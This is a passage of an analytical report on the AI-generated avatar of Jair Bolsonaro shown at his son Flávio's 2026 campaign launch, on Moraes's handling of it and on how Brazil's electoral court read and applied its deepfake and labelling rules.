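If Bolsonaro knew nothing about the avatar, he did nothing for Moraes to punish. The two closest precedents, both from 2025, suggest that his own part mattered. In July, other people posted his words online while he was banned from social media. Moraes called it an isolated irregularity, noted that the defence denied any intent, and did not jail him. Correio Braziliense's *Entrevista pode, mas cortes nas redes, não* (2025) reported supporters' complaints that the rule was unclear, since somebody else could use a clip of his remarks and get him jailed. If his lawyers were right, the avatar's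 words, unlike those posted in July, were not even his own.

Moraes was much stricter less than two weeks later, when he put Bolsonaro under house arrest. According to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, Moraes held that Bolsonaro had used the accounts of allies, including three of his sons, to spread messages that encouraged attacks on the Supreme Court. But Bolsonaro had contributed to that material himself by telephoning the Copacabana rally.

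If Bolsonaro knew nothing, Moraes believed that Flávio and the PL would have disrespected his order, but it is debatable how far a judge who supervises one man's sentence can bind his son and his party. Moraes punished Flávio over the letter by taking away Flávio's visits to his father, which was clearly within his power because the visits were part of the prison regime. He had already done this by 25 July, so he had little left to threaten Flávio with under the sentence except a longer ban.

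Punishing Flávio may not have deterred the campaign much. Azedo (2026), in *Moraes proíbe Bolsonaro de ver o filho*, wrote that campaign strategists thought the suspension of visits did Flávio more good than harm, at a time when he was benefiting from the letter. Flávio presumably did not want his father back in a cell, but a threat to send him there was credible only if Moraes was willing to punish the father for something the son had done.

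### Was Bolsonaro likely to face a penalty?

Ivar Hartmann, an associate professor of law at Insper in São Paulo, thought the avatar did not break the terms of Bolsonaro's house arrest. He told Brito and Magalhaes that Bolsonaro could argue that he had neither recorded nor authorised the message. Hartmann thought the electoral court's AI rules were the more complex issue, because the defence could argue that they covered only deceptive content that damaged the fairness of the election.

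His prediction about the father seems to have been right, at least up to late August. It rests on the reasonable idea that a court needs evidence before it makes a prisoner's punishment harsher. The lawyers had denied everything, and no public evidence contradicted them.

The critics argued instead that the video defeated the purpose of the ban, whether or not Bolsonaro could be punished for it. If "he didn't know" is a sufficient defense, a prisoner's allies can say whatever they like in his voice as long as they don't tell him. The PT wanted the words "including by third parties" to close this gap, and it is hard to see what else those words add to a ban that already covered Bolsonaro himself.

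However, the avatar added very little to what Bolsonaro had told voters in his letter, and Flávio was free to say in every speech that his father had chosen him.

A ban broad enough to cover the video must still allow ordinary campaigning, including the PL's banners and cardboard figures of Bolsonaro. Flávio used one of these figures at the November vigil, which contributed to the request for his father's detention, but Jornal do Tocantins attributed the vigil's role in the request to the organisation of the event, not the cardboard figure.

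A workable rule would be to prohibit messages that speak as Bolsonaro in the first person. A poster or a speech by Flávio conveys that Jair Bolsonaro supports him, whereas the avatar said "I" and made an appeal. If Moraes had adopted this rule, the avatar would have violated it despite its disclosure, and its makers would have been responsible unless there was evidence that Bolsonaro took part. The PT was probably right about the ban's purpose, and Hartmann was probably right about who could be punished under it.

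### Whose case was it?

Three members of the electoral court thought Moraes should not have asked about the video, because they considered it part of the October election and therefore a matter for their court, not the Supreme Court, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do TSE veem interferência de Moraes em cobrança sobre IA* (2026). The tension lasted into mid-August, when Jornal de Brasília's *Avatar de Bolsonaro causa atrito entre TSE e STF* (2026) reported that justices had warned that Moraes's interference could harm the fight against fake news before the election.

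The electoral court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, was handling a separate complaint about the same video. He had already told the press that campaigns may use AI as long as they do not use it to harm someone, but he declined to comment on the case. Souza described him and Moraes as on opposite sides.

Moraes had a good answer to part of the criticism. The judge who supervises a sentence decides whether the prisoner has broken its terms, and the electoral court had no power to send Bolsonaro back to prison or keep him at home. Once the PT had filed its petition, Moraes had to respond to it.

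Moraes also suggested that an unauthorised video could be a deepfake under electoral law. He cited an electoral court ruling, published on 20 May, against a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza who had used AI to alter the images and voices of international public figures. Mac Cord and Souza reported that the court had held that altering content for electoral purposes violated the law even without proof that it could mislead voters. Nunes Marques and his colleagues on the electoral court were about to decide a very similar issue, and Moraes, a former president of that court, was telling them how he interpreted the law. The judges had a fair complaint about this part of the order, though not about his questions to the defence.

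Sergio Moro attacked the order from outside the courts. As a judge, he convicted Lula in 2017 in a case that the Supreme Court later annulled. He then became Jair Bolsonaro's justice minister and broke with him in 2020. By July 2026 he was a senator and back in Bolsonaro's camp, according to *Ex-juiz, Sergio Moro ataca a Justiça para defender Jair Bolsonaro* (Caniato, 2026). Moro called Moraes the *ministro da execução penal*, roughly "the justice for sentence enforcement". He may have meant that Moraes should stick to that job and leave the election alone, or that a Supreme Court justice should not be doing that job. As an ally of the Bolsonaros, Moro had a political reason to object. The electoral judges had less political reason, but they had their own court's authority to protect.

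## What did Brazil's election rules say about AI likenesses?

On 25 July 2026, one electoral court rule allowed campaigns to use AI if they labelled it. Another banned synthetic audio and video of a person made to help or harm a candidate. The avatar came with a disclosure, but it was also a synthetic video of a person made to help a candidate. Its legality depended on what the court meant by "deep fake", a term its rules used but did not properly explain.

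The rules are in Resolution 23.610 of 2019, the general regulation on electoral propaganda from Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE). The court added most of the AI provisions in February 2024 with *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) and revised them on 2 March 2026 with *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). Kassio Nunes Marques, who became the court's president later in 2026, led the revision, and all seven judges approved it.

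### Did the rules apply before the official campaign?

The convention took place three weeks before the official campaign opened, but this timing did not exempt the avatar from the AI rules. Article 3-C, which dates from 2024, extends those rules to political and electoral content published outside the campaign period.

Since March 2026, internal party propaganda that a party puts online has had to follow the election law's internet provisions where they apply. The PL streamed the whole convention on YouTube, so calling it an internal party event was not enough to exempt it either.

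Article 3-A of the court's rules also lets judges infer an explicit request for votes from any words that convey the same content as "vote for". Judges therefore had to consider the meaning of the avatar's closing slogan, that the future is "Flávio Bolsonaro President", and not just whether the speech used the word "vote".

### The duty to label

Article 9-B applies to electoral propaganda that uses AI to create, replace, omit, blend or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed. Whoever is responsible for the material must state explicitly, prominently and accessibly that it is fabricated or manipulated, and must name the technology used. Audio needs a notice at the start. A still image needs a watermark and a mention in its audio description, and a video needs all three.

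The avatar did fairly well on this test. Its weak point was that the spoken notice named no technology beyond "artificial intelligence".

The labeling requirement exempts improvements to picture or sound quality, logos and other graphics, and customary campaign devices, such as a montage that puts a candidate and a supporter in one photograph. PL politicians were already posting composite pictures with Bolsonaro that look much like such a montage. Flávio's lawyers used similar reasoning when they compared the avatar to masks and paper dolls, but the exemption for customary devices only removes the duty to label, and the rules' example is a still picture.

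Article 9-B also mentions avatars by name. A campaign that uses chatbots, avatars or other synthetic content to communicate with people must label them. It also may not simulate *interlocução*, which implies a two-way exchange, with the candidate or any other real person. The Bolsonaro avatar was a fixed video that did not respond to viewers, so it probably did not break the ban on simulated exchanges. A version that took questions from the audience would have broken it, even if labeled.

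### The ban on falsehoods and the ban on likenesses

Article 9-C contains two prohibitions. The main clause bans fabricated or manipulated content that spreads notoriously untrue or decontextualised facts and could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the election. This clause was a poor fit for the avatar, because the avatar said at once that it was a simulation and its main political message, that Jair Bolsonaro wanted his son to be president, was true.

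Paragraph 1 was a much bigger problem for the campaign, because it does not mention falsehood. It bans the use of synthetic audio or video to harm or favour a candidacy if the content was digitally generated or manipulated "to create, replace, or alter the image or voice" of a living, dead or fictitious person. The ban applies "even with authorization", and the paragraph ends with the words "deep fake" in brackets.

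Read literally, that paragraph covers the avatar, because the PL showed a digitally generated video with the image and voice of a living person to help Flávio. The paragraph makes no exception for labelled material.

Consent was not a defence either. Paragraph 1 does not require a lack of consent, although Moraes made it part of the offence in his order of 28 July, which Correio Braziliense (2026) quoted. Bolsonaro's answer about whether he had consented mattered a great deal for his house arrest, but under the text of the electoral rule it did not affect whether the video was lawful.

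### Why the two rules conflict

The conflict between Articles 9-B and 9-C was well known before the convention. In February, *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, by the electoral law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026), pointed out that the two articles use the same verbs about the same technology. Article 9-B lets a campaign "create" or "replace" images and sounds if it discloses this, while Article 9-C forbids it to "create" or "replace" a person's image or voice if the result is a deepfake. The court had given no practical test for telling the two apart. The paper called the result a "self-service" of provisions, in which each side picks whichever one suits its case.

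They blamed this partly on changes in technology. A classic deepfake altered existing footage, usually by swapping a face, whereas generative AI was supposed to make something new. By 2026 generative tools could produce an equally convincing likeness without original video, so how a likeness was made no longer distinguished what the court wanted to ban from what it wanted to allow.

Coura and colleagues thought the existing ban was too broad, and complained that it caught clones that candidates might use to save money or make their material more accessible. They proposed protecting real people's identities, whatever the tool. Campaigns could use AI openly for scenery, special effects and invented narrators, but could not reuse identifiable existing material to simulate a real person's face or voice. This would apply even with the person's permission, because they might have consented under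 pressure or for strategic reasons. The proposal would almost certainly still have barred the PL's avatar video, since a voice clone needs recordings of the voice.

The Brazilian Academy of Electoral and Political Law sent the court proposals based on this work before the court's public hearings in early February. The court received 326 suggestions on the propaganda rules and changed many of the rules, but it did not change Article 9-C.

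In March, the free-speech group Artigo 19 and two research organisations published a technical note on the new rules, *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026). According to the note, the electoral courts had still not settled what a deepfake was, and paragraph 1 could be read in two ways. The strict reading bans any synthetic image or voice of a person, even if nobody meant to mislead voters. The narrower reading bans only content that is hyper-realistic and also looks authentic.

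A label matters only on the narrower reading. If a video opens with a notice that it is fake, it is hard to argue that it looks authentic.

There are good textual arguments for both readings. The words "even with authorization" and "favour" suggest that the court had friendly likenesses in mind as well as smears. The inclusion of fictitious people also suggests this, because an invented character has no real views for a video to misrepresent.

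Under the strict reading, however, Article 9-B's instructions for labeling video avatars would have little purpose, because nearly every video avatar would be illegal. The ban on likenesses is also a paragraph of an article whose main clause is about harmful falsehoods, and Coura and colleagues noted that in Brazilian drafting a paragraph should complement its main clause or make an exception to it.

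### The 72-hour rule

The March 2026 revision added another ban, which got most of the attention in reports such as *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026). From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is properly labeled. Nunes Marques said the aim was to avoid unwanted surprises at the most critical time.

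Boselli and colleagues thought the court probably had a case from Buenos Aires in mind. Hours before a local election there in 2025, an AI video showed the former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn.

The PL showed the avatar ten weeks before the first round, so the 72-hour rule did not apply to it. Boselli and colleagues observed that the rule may ban something that Article 9-C already banned at all times. But if Article 9-C already banned labelled likenesses, the judges had no need to ban them separately for four days. The separate ban therefore suggests that labelled likenesses may have been legal during the rest of the year.

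The two rules overlap only partly, because the 72-hour rule also covers still images, while paragraph 1 covers only audio and video. Still, the phrase "even if labelled" makes most sense if the judges assumed that some labelled likenesses were allowed during the rest of the campaign. The PL could reasonably have concluded this in July.

### Penalties and the duties of platforms

The possible penalties range from a fine to the end of a candidacy. A judge can order the removal of unlawful AI content and impose a fine under Article 57-D of the election law. Correio Braziliense (2026) gave the fine as 5,000 to 30,000 reais, which is trivial for a presidential campaign.

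Paragraph 2 of Article 9-C is far more severe. It treats a breach of either prohibition in the article as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, which leads to the loss of the candidate's registration or, after the election, of the office. A companion regulation, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.757* (2026), is a little more flexible, treating unlawful synthetic content as misuse of the media, and as abuse of political and economic power only if the circumstances justify it. When Nunes Marques presented it, he noted that the court's instructions cannot create penalties that the law does not already contain.

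The court also made AI cases easier to prove. If a complainant would have too much difficulty proving digital manipulation, a judge can require the other side to show how and at what stages it used AI. Boselli and colleagues worried that campaigns would abuse this rule by challenging genuine recordings, which can be very difficult to authenticate. The rule mattered less for the avatar because everyone agreed that it was made with AI, though such an order might have revealed who produced it and with what software.

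Platforms have duties of their own:

- They must act against notoriously false content that could affect the integrity of the election, without waiting for a court order.
- They share liability if, during the election period, they fail to take down synthetic content immediately when it lacks the required label or falls under one of the bans.
- If they sell political promotion, they must give advertisers a field for declaring the use of AI and prepare a plan for complying with the rules.

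It was unclear what the second duty required of YouTube, which hosted the convention streams, because the judges had not yet agreed on how to read Article 9-C. The 2024 version of the duty had covered only AI content that broke the labelling rules, but the 2026 version added content that is banned outright. On the strict reading of the article, a platform might have to remove a clearly labelled video at once, while on the narrower reading it would be deleting lawful political speech.

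### How courts had applied the rules

The 2024 municipal elections were the first test of the new rules. In *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, Leite and Azeredo (2025) found 310 rulings mentioning artificial intelligence that panels of the regional electoral courts issued between March and December 2024. Not all of these dealt with the new rules. Leite and Azeredo examined several in detail. Judges generally asked whether the content was false or insulting, whether an ordinary person would notice the manipulation, and how far it had spread.

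In the north-eastern state of Maranhão, the regional court tolerated a video in which a well-known newsreader seemed to announce that missing councillors had finally turned up. It found the video humorous and the manipulation unsophisticated. The same court punished another video, in which politicians appeared to confess to belonging to a gang. It reasoned that the editing might look crude to lawyers, but the audience was a town of about 45,000 voters with very different levels of education. In Sergipe, judges accepted that a candidate's praise for his opponent was fake, but found no evidence that it had spread widely enough to upset the election.

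These courts mostly considered deception and harm, which suggests a reading close to the narrower one. A labelled avatar of a man who really supported the candidate would have had a good chance of being allowed.

The electoral court (TSE) ruled much more strictly on 8 May 2026, in the case that Moraes later cited against the avatar. Evandro Leitão, the PT's candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, had posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him with the phrase "Closed with Leitão". The first judge fined him 15,000 reais, but the regional court cancelled the fine because it did not believe such a video could help or harm anyone's candidacy. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a TSE judge, restored the fine in a decision he made alone. The full court unanimously rejected Leitão's appeal against that decision in *Regimental Appeal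 in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026).

According to the TSE's summary, Leitão argued that the video was an obvious joke, edited too crudely to fool voters. He also argued that paragraph 1 applies only when the conditions in the main clause of Article 9-C are met. Villas Bôas Cueva, who also wrote the full court's judgment, rejected both arguments. He held that the ban has an "objective nature", so falsifying content for electoral purposes breaks it even without proof that the content could mislead anyone. The TSE also cited two 2025 decisions by single judges, one of which upheld a fine for a fake endorsement by Donald Trump.

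The judgment was unfavorable to the PL. If it does not matter whether a video could mislead voters, a label that stops it from misleading them should not matter either. Flávio's lawyers could still argue that his case differs, because Leitão had not disclosed the AI and the celebrities he depicted had never endorsed him, whereas Bolsonaro had endorsed Flávio in writing. But Villas Bôas Cueva's reasoning did not depend on these differences. Despite the severe wording of paragraph 2, Leitão, who had won the election, was only fined.

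On 14 August, with the complaint about the avatar still undecided, the court seemed to lean the other way. This time the PL had brought the complaint, about a realistic AI video that Lindbergh Farias, a PT congressman, posted on Instagram in June. It showed Lula's team beating Flávio's at football, and the caption linked the Bolsonaros to organised crime. By the PL's count, the video had 30,600 views.

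In the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the judges unanimously upheld André Mendonça's interim order to take the video down. Mendonça wrote that satire and harsh criticism deserve strong protection, but he objected that the video showed realistic images of public figures without a clear label, which could confuse people scrolling quickly through social media. He ordered Farias not to repost it without identifying it as AI, which implies that a labelled version would have been acceptable. He did not cite the Leitão judgment.

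Another judge, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, agreed with the result but wrote separately to defend the strict reading. He argued that inventing speech for a person is unlawful in itself, even if it deceives nobody and is meant to benefit that person's own side, because voters should decide based on what people really said. Under that reasoning, the avatar would have been unlawful. But no other judge joined his opinion, and Villas Bôas Cueva, who had written the Leitão judgment three months earlier, sided with Mendonça without comment.

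## Why did the electoral court decline to punish the campaign?

The electoral court (TSE) declined to punish the campaign because four of its seven judges held that the avatar's endorsement of Flávio was not electoral propaganda. They ruled on 1 September 2026, two weeks into the official campaign. In the same judgment, the court limited its deepfake ban to propaganda and defined unlawful deepfakes. The avatar probably fits that definition, so the campaign escaped punishment because of the setting in which it had shown the video.

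### The petition and the defence

The Federação Brasil da Esperança filed the complaint on 26 July, the day after the convention. The federation is an alliance of the PT, the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB) and the Green Party (PV) that Brazilian law treats as one party. The PT's petition to Moraes about the terms of Bolsonaro's house arrest was a separate case.

The federation alleged that the video was early electoral propaganda and broke the ban on using deepfakes to help or harm a candidate, according to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026). It asked the court to take the video down and penalise Flávio. TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reported that the penalty at issue was a fine.

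Flávio's lawyers told the court that the avatar was a "technological puppet" with watermarks, that it had harmed nobody and that it did not ask for votes. They won with another argument, that the video was part of a party convention and so could not be early propaganda.

Before the court heard the case, its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, had said publicly that campaigns may use AI unless they use it to harm someone, and that nobody should treat its use as a crime, since it was part of everyday life. Souza took these remarks as a sign of how the court would handle the complaint. The court's rule bans deepfakes that favour a candidate as well as those that harm one. Under a harm test alone, the federation would have had a weak case, because the avatar praised one candidate and attacked none of his rivals. In September, Nunes Marques relied on other grounds.

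### How the judges voted

Nunes Marques was also the rapporteur, the judge who studies a case and proposes a decision to the others. André Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira voted with him. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented.

Jair Bolsonaro appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court, and Lula appointed Toffoli. Ferreira and Villas Bôas Cueva, who took opposite sides, both sit on the Superior Court of Justice. Dilma Rousseff, Lula's successor and a fellow PT member, appointed them to that court in 2011. Lula appointed Azevedo Marques and Aranha to the electoral court's seats for lawyers.

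Meio News gives the results of three votes:

- The judges rejected the federation's request by four votes to three.
- They held by five to two that the deepfake ban applies only to electoral propaganda. Villas Bôas Cueva and Azevedo Marques disagreed, but Aranha sided with the majority.
- They held by four to three that streaming a convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early propaganda. Judges have to consider its content, its language, the people it addresses and the context.

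The rulings on propaganda and streaming and the definition of a deepfake form a *tese*, a short statement of law for use in other cases. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the judgment could affect more than 50 cases, including some about simulated endorsements and invented polls. The *tese* therefore mattered more to most candidates than whether Flávio was fined.

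Accounts differ on how final the decision was. Meio News describes the federation's request as urgent, which would normally mean the court refused an interim order. TVT News reports that the judges refused to impose a fine, which would normally end the case.

### What makes a deepfake unlawful

According to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito* (2026), a deepfake must meet three criteria to be unlawful:

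1. The content is synthetic.
2. It is realistic enough to be able to confuse voters.
3. It creates or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person.

Nunes Marques also listed things that are not deepfakes, including stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures that do not look real, improvements to picture or sound quality, and graphic elements such as logos.

The majority settled the dispute over whether the ban covered every synthetic likeness or only convincing ones. It required both realism and verisimilitude, according to *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (Coura, 2026).

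Villas Bôas Cueva wanted a much wider definition, under which synthetic content made to help or harm a candidate is a deepfake regardless of how realistic it looks. Azevedo Marques thought the existing resolution already banned deepfakes broadly, the view he had defended in August.

Only the avatar's realism was open to argument, since the video opened with a disclosure that it was a simulation, and the avatar reproduced the image and voice of a living man. Flávio's lawyers called the avatar a puppet, but its makers had tried to reproduce Bolsonaro's actual face and voice, so it was hardly a stylised avatar or a caricature. If the case had depended on the definition, the campaign's best argument would have been that nobody could be confused after the opening disclosure.

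The majority did not need that argument. Terra reported that the limit to electoral propaganda led them not to punish Flávio, because his side had used the likeness only at the convention. Richter (2026), in *TSE rejeita ação para derrubar imagem de Jair Bolsonaro feita por IA*, reported that the judges did not consider the video irregular propaganda, and aRede's *TSE rejeita ação para derrubar imagem de Bolsonaro feita por IA* (2026) gave the convention as the reason.

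The English-language newsletter The Brazilian Report described the ruling differently. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, wrote that the court settled on a definition and then concluded that the avatar "did not qualify". This is correct if it means that the court found no unlawful deepfake. But a campaign manager could take it to mean that a labelled, realistic likeness is not a deepfake, a question the judges did not have to decide.

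Changing the definition of a deepfake would not have changed the result. Under Villas Bôas Cueva's definition, the avatar would clearly have been a deepfake, but a ban limited to propaganda still would not have applied, because four judges did not regard the video as propaganda. Aranha's vote also shows that the result depended on whether the video counted as propaganda, since she accepted the limit and still voted against Flávio.

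The majority's limit has some basis in the rules. The main clause of Article 9-C, which contains the ban, refers to content used "in electoral propaganda". Paragraph 1, on deepfakes, does not repeat those words, but Villas Bôas Cueva interpreted it as including them in May, when he wrote for the TSE in the case of the Fortaleza candidate Evandro Leitão. But Article 3-C extends the AI rules to political and electoral content outside the campaign period. The majority's limit seems to narrow the effect of that article, though the article would still apply to early propaganda.

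### Did streaming take the video beyond the convention?

All three dissenters argued that even if the PL could lawfully show the video to people in the convention hall, streaming it live on social media was unlawful because it took the video beyond the convention, Terra reported.

*TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026) reports that Nunes Marques thought the convention remained a closed event despite the YouTube broadcast. He distinguished political support addressed to party members from propaganda addressed to the electorate, and he found no explicit request for votes. He did not think that using AI at a convention showed, by itself, that the party meant to get around electoral law.

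There is a good practical case for his position. Brazilian election law lets politicians announce they are running and collect endorsements before the campaign, as long as they do not explicitly ask for votes. The propaganda rules that the TSE (2026) revised in March also allow parties and would-be candidates to stream pre-campaign events live on their channels. The PL had used its own channel and Flávio's. If streaming alone turned an endorsement into propaganda, Netanyahu's message and Tarcísio's speech might have been illegal too.

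The majority said only that streaming does not *automatically* make an endorsement propaganda, so they still had to apply their four factors to this video. The language favours Flávio, because the avatar spoke to "everyone" there and asked them to welcome his candidacy. The content is less helpful to him, because the speech ended with a slogan naming the office he sought.

The other two factors favour the federation. Anyone could watch online, whether or not they belonged to the PL. The party had accepted Flávio as its candidate months before, so its members hardly needed Jair Bolsonaro to persuade them. The organisers of the campaign launch very likely meant to reach people outside the hall as well.

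According to TVT News, the dissenters also argued that judges should take the AI manipulation into account whether or not the video explicitly asked for votes. This is probably the best objection to the judgment, and Article 3-A of the court's rules supports it. Under that article, electoral content can count as early propaganda even without a request for votes if it uses a method that the rules forbid during the campaign. The majority asked whether the video was propaganda before asking whether the deepfake ban applied. On the dissenters' approach, using a banned deepfake could itself make the video propaganda.

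The football video that the PT congressman Lindbergh Farias posted in June is also an awkward comparison for the court. On 14 August, the same seven judges unanimously upheld an order to remove it as apparent early propaganda, so content posted before the campaign could break the rules. His video had no label and mocked an opponent, while the avatar came with a disclosure and supported an ally. Farias, who the TSE noted had about 727,000 Instagram followers, had also posted directly to the public, with no party meeting as the primary audience. These differences are real, but they do not explain why an open YouTube stream counts as a closed event.

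Admar Gonzaga, a former judge of the electoral court, had defended the video along similar lines before the ruling. He has worked as a lawyer for the Bolsonaro family, though not on Jair Bolsonaro's defence in the dispute with Moraes (Amorim, 2026, *Os argumentos de um ex-ministro do TSE que não vê ilegalidade*). Gonzaga said that the campaign had not started and that the convention was an internal meeting in a reserved space, restricted to members. He also said that everyone already knew Jair supported his son, and that the video contained no message to voters.

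The point about timing is weak, given the order against Farias. The description of the convention as an internal meeting is close to what the majority held, but YouTube raises the same problem for it. Gonzaga was right that voters learned nothing false about whom Jair Bolsonaro supported. That would answer a charge of spreading falsehoods, but the ban on deepfakes applies whether or not the endorsement is true. The slogan about the next president also suggests that the message was meant for the electorate, not only for party members.

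Souza defended the campaign more modestly, observing that the rules had not anticipated an AI video at a convention. Fining a party over a gap in the rules can seem unfair, especially when the party disclosed what it was doing. Still, the campaign's lawyers had discussed the risks beforehand, and the penalty would have been small.

### How the ruling fits with the May judgment

Nunes Marques said that the court was "at this moment" defining how its rules apply to new forms of communication. But it had ruled on the deepfake ban less than four months earlier, in May, when it unanimously upheld Leitão's fine for fake celebrity endorsements without requiring proof that they could mislead voters.

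Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Ferreira all joined that judgment, so three of the four judges in the September majority had previously supported a reading under which deception did not matter. The fourth, Toffoli, was not on the panel in May, when Cármen Lúcia was the court's president. Mendonça, acting alone, had also upheld the fine for a fake Donald Trump endorsement in 2025.

The two judgments can be reconciled in theory, because a court could require a video to look real without requiring proof that it was likely to mislead anybody. Judges could assess the video's realism by watching it, and its likely effect on voters would be irrelevant.

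That fits poorly with Terra's version of the *tese*, which requires the realism to be capable of confusing voters. It also does little to help Leitão, whose argument that his video was too crude to fool voters would have had a good chance under the September definition.

It isn't clear how the three judges explained the change. They decided the Leitão case in a virtual session, in which judges file their votes online over several days, so they may have given the definition less attention than they did in September. Terra described the September position as a new understanding that applied from then on. This put any campaign that had followed the May judgment and not used its own avatars in July and August at a disadvantage.

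### Four examples

The same video in a television advertisement would probably be unlawful. Brazilian parties cannot buy television time for campaigning, but they receive free slots, which they use to seek votes. A video in one of those slots is plainly propaganda, so the argument about the convention would no longer apply. The likeness would still be synthetic, realistic and of a living person. Flávio's lawyers would have to rely on the disclosure, and it is uncertain whether that would be enough.

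A cartoon Bolsonaro would probably be lawful, because Nunes Marques excluded unrealistic drawings and caricatures from the definition of a deepfake. A campaign that made the cartoon with AI might still have to label it, and could not use it to spread harmful falsehoods. If the cartoon spoke in a convincing clone of Bolsonaro's voice, a judge could find that the voice was a deepfake, because the definition covers a person's image or voice.

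Under Villas Bôas Cueva's definition, even a silent AI cartoon could be unlawful if the campaign used it to help Flávio. That seems excessive and is a good reason to prefer some kind of realism test. But his definition would be easier to apply, because judges would not have to decide how crude a face must be before it stops looking real. Viewers, or regional courts, could easily disagree about that.

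A labelled, realistic avatar shown during the campaign is the hardest case. Suppose the PL posted a new video in mid-September with a watermark, the name of the software and a notice on screen throughout. It would comply with the labelling rule better than the July video did, and even viewers who started watching ten seconds in would see the notice. But it would be propaganda that looked and sounded like Bolsonaro, so its legality would depend on whether a label can stop a realistic likeness from confusing voters. In the last 72 hours before the vote, a separate rule would ban it even with a label.

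An unlabelled voice message in which a cloned Bolsonaro asks people to vote for Flávio would almost certainly be unlawful if the campaign sent it to voters, because it would meet all three parts of the definition and break the labelling rule. The majority and the dissenters would most likely agree on this. A voice message can also be more convincing than a video, since listeners can't check the speaker's lips or eyes for mistakes.

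The answer could change if a supporter sent the same message to a family WhatsApp group. The court's propaganda rules have long exempted messages that individuals send privately or in restricted groups. Since the September judgment confines the deepfake ban to propaganda, that exemption could cover a fake much more deceptive than the avatar. Other laws might still apply, for instance if the message defamed somebody.

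### Can a labelled likeness confuse a voter?

The published accounts of the judgment word the realism requirement differently. Terra reports that the content must be able to confuse the voter, while Meio News reports that it must be realistic enough to simulate a real recording. The two versions usually lead to the same result for an unlabelled fake, but they may not for a labelled one.

If the test is whether the video could pass for a real recording, the avatar would fail even with a notice across the screen, because a label doesn't change how the face and voice look and sound. If the test is whether the video could confuse voters, a judge would have to consider what voters see and hear as a whole, including the label, and the avatar's opening words would count strongly in its favour.

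A labelled video can still confuse people who see only part of it, or who see a copy with the disclosure cut out. In the Farias case, Mendonça had recognised the risk that people would watch inattentively, but he treated it as a reason to require a clear label, not to ban the football video.

Voters can also be confused about who is speaking. Someone may know that a computer made the picture and still assume that Bolsonaro wrote or approved the words. If his lawyers told the truth, that assumption would have been wrong in July. A "made with AI" notice doesn't correct it. A more useful notice would also name whoever wrote the script and state whether the person shown had agreed to it.

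In Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026), Luís Antônio da Silva Filho, an electoral lawyer who heads a local bar association's committee on electoral law, saw signs of a possible violation if the campaign had used AI to simulate a statement that Bolsonaro never authentically made. But he also explained the ban as one on content that can mislead voters. These two tests can give different results, because the avatar could easily simulate such a statement in a way that would not mislead voters.

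The judges did not settle on 1 September whether a label makes a realistic avatar lawful. Nunes Marques's list of exceptions suggests that it does not, because he exempted avatars that look stylised but not realistic ones that carry a label. The ban contains no exception for labels either. Mendonça's order against Farias suggests the opposite, and all seven judges had upheld it, although Azevedo Marques did so with a reservation. On balance, the text favours treating a labelled, realistic avatar as unlawful propaganda, but a campaign willing to take the risk could find support in the court's decisions.

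## How was AI used in the rest of the campaign, and who won?

Lula won the runoff by 51.8% to 48.2%, three weeks after Flávio Bolsonaro had led the first round on 4 October by about 47% to 45%. Apart from the avatar, the best-documented AI material from the campaign shows invented people. Some of it was more likely than the avatar to deceive voters, including an image that drew two million views with no disclosure that it was made with AI.

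### Did the avatar appear again?

It is unclear whether the campaign used the avatar again after 25 July. The PL had reportedly been preparing to do so, but when the electoral court ruled on 1 September, the majority understood that Flávio's side had used it only at the convention. A month later, *'Digital Armies' and Disinformation* (Orr Bueno, 2026), an article on technology and the election, included a picture of the avatar from the July launch.

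The campaign had good reasons not to use the avatar again. Correio do Brasil's *Avatar de Jair Bolsonaro causa dor de cabeça para campanha do filho* (2026) pointed out that when Jair Bolsonaro's lawyers denied any link to the video, they left his son's team to answer for it alone. The newspaper, which is openly hostile to the Bolsonaros, expected Flávio to say that he had not known the party would show the video and that the official campaign had not yet begun. Neither argument would have worked a second time, because Flávio could hardly have claimed to be surprised again and the official campaign began on 16 August.

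Using the avatar again would also have been riskier for his father. Even if Jair Bolsonaro hadn't known about it in July, he presumably did after Moraes questioned his lawyers about it. And the September judgment offered little protection for showing the avatar in an advertisement.

Flávio had safer ways to remind voters of his father: the surname, the letter of 11 July and relatives who could speak publicly, as Michelle, Eduardo and Carlos had done at the launch. Genuine old footage was also safer, because the deepfake ban covers only synthetic media, but an old clip re-edited as a new endorsement might have raised the question of whether it fell under Moraes's ban on manifestos.

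### Invented supporters

Several videos show an AI-generated woman in a blue and white skirt dancing beside Flávio at one of his rallies. *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026) reports that the videos drew millions of views and describes the woman as an attractive representation of Bolsonaro's supporters that extended the candidate's reach.

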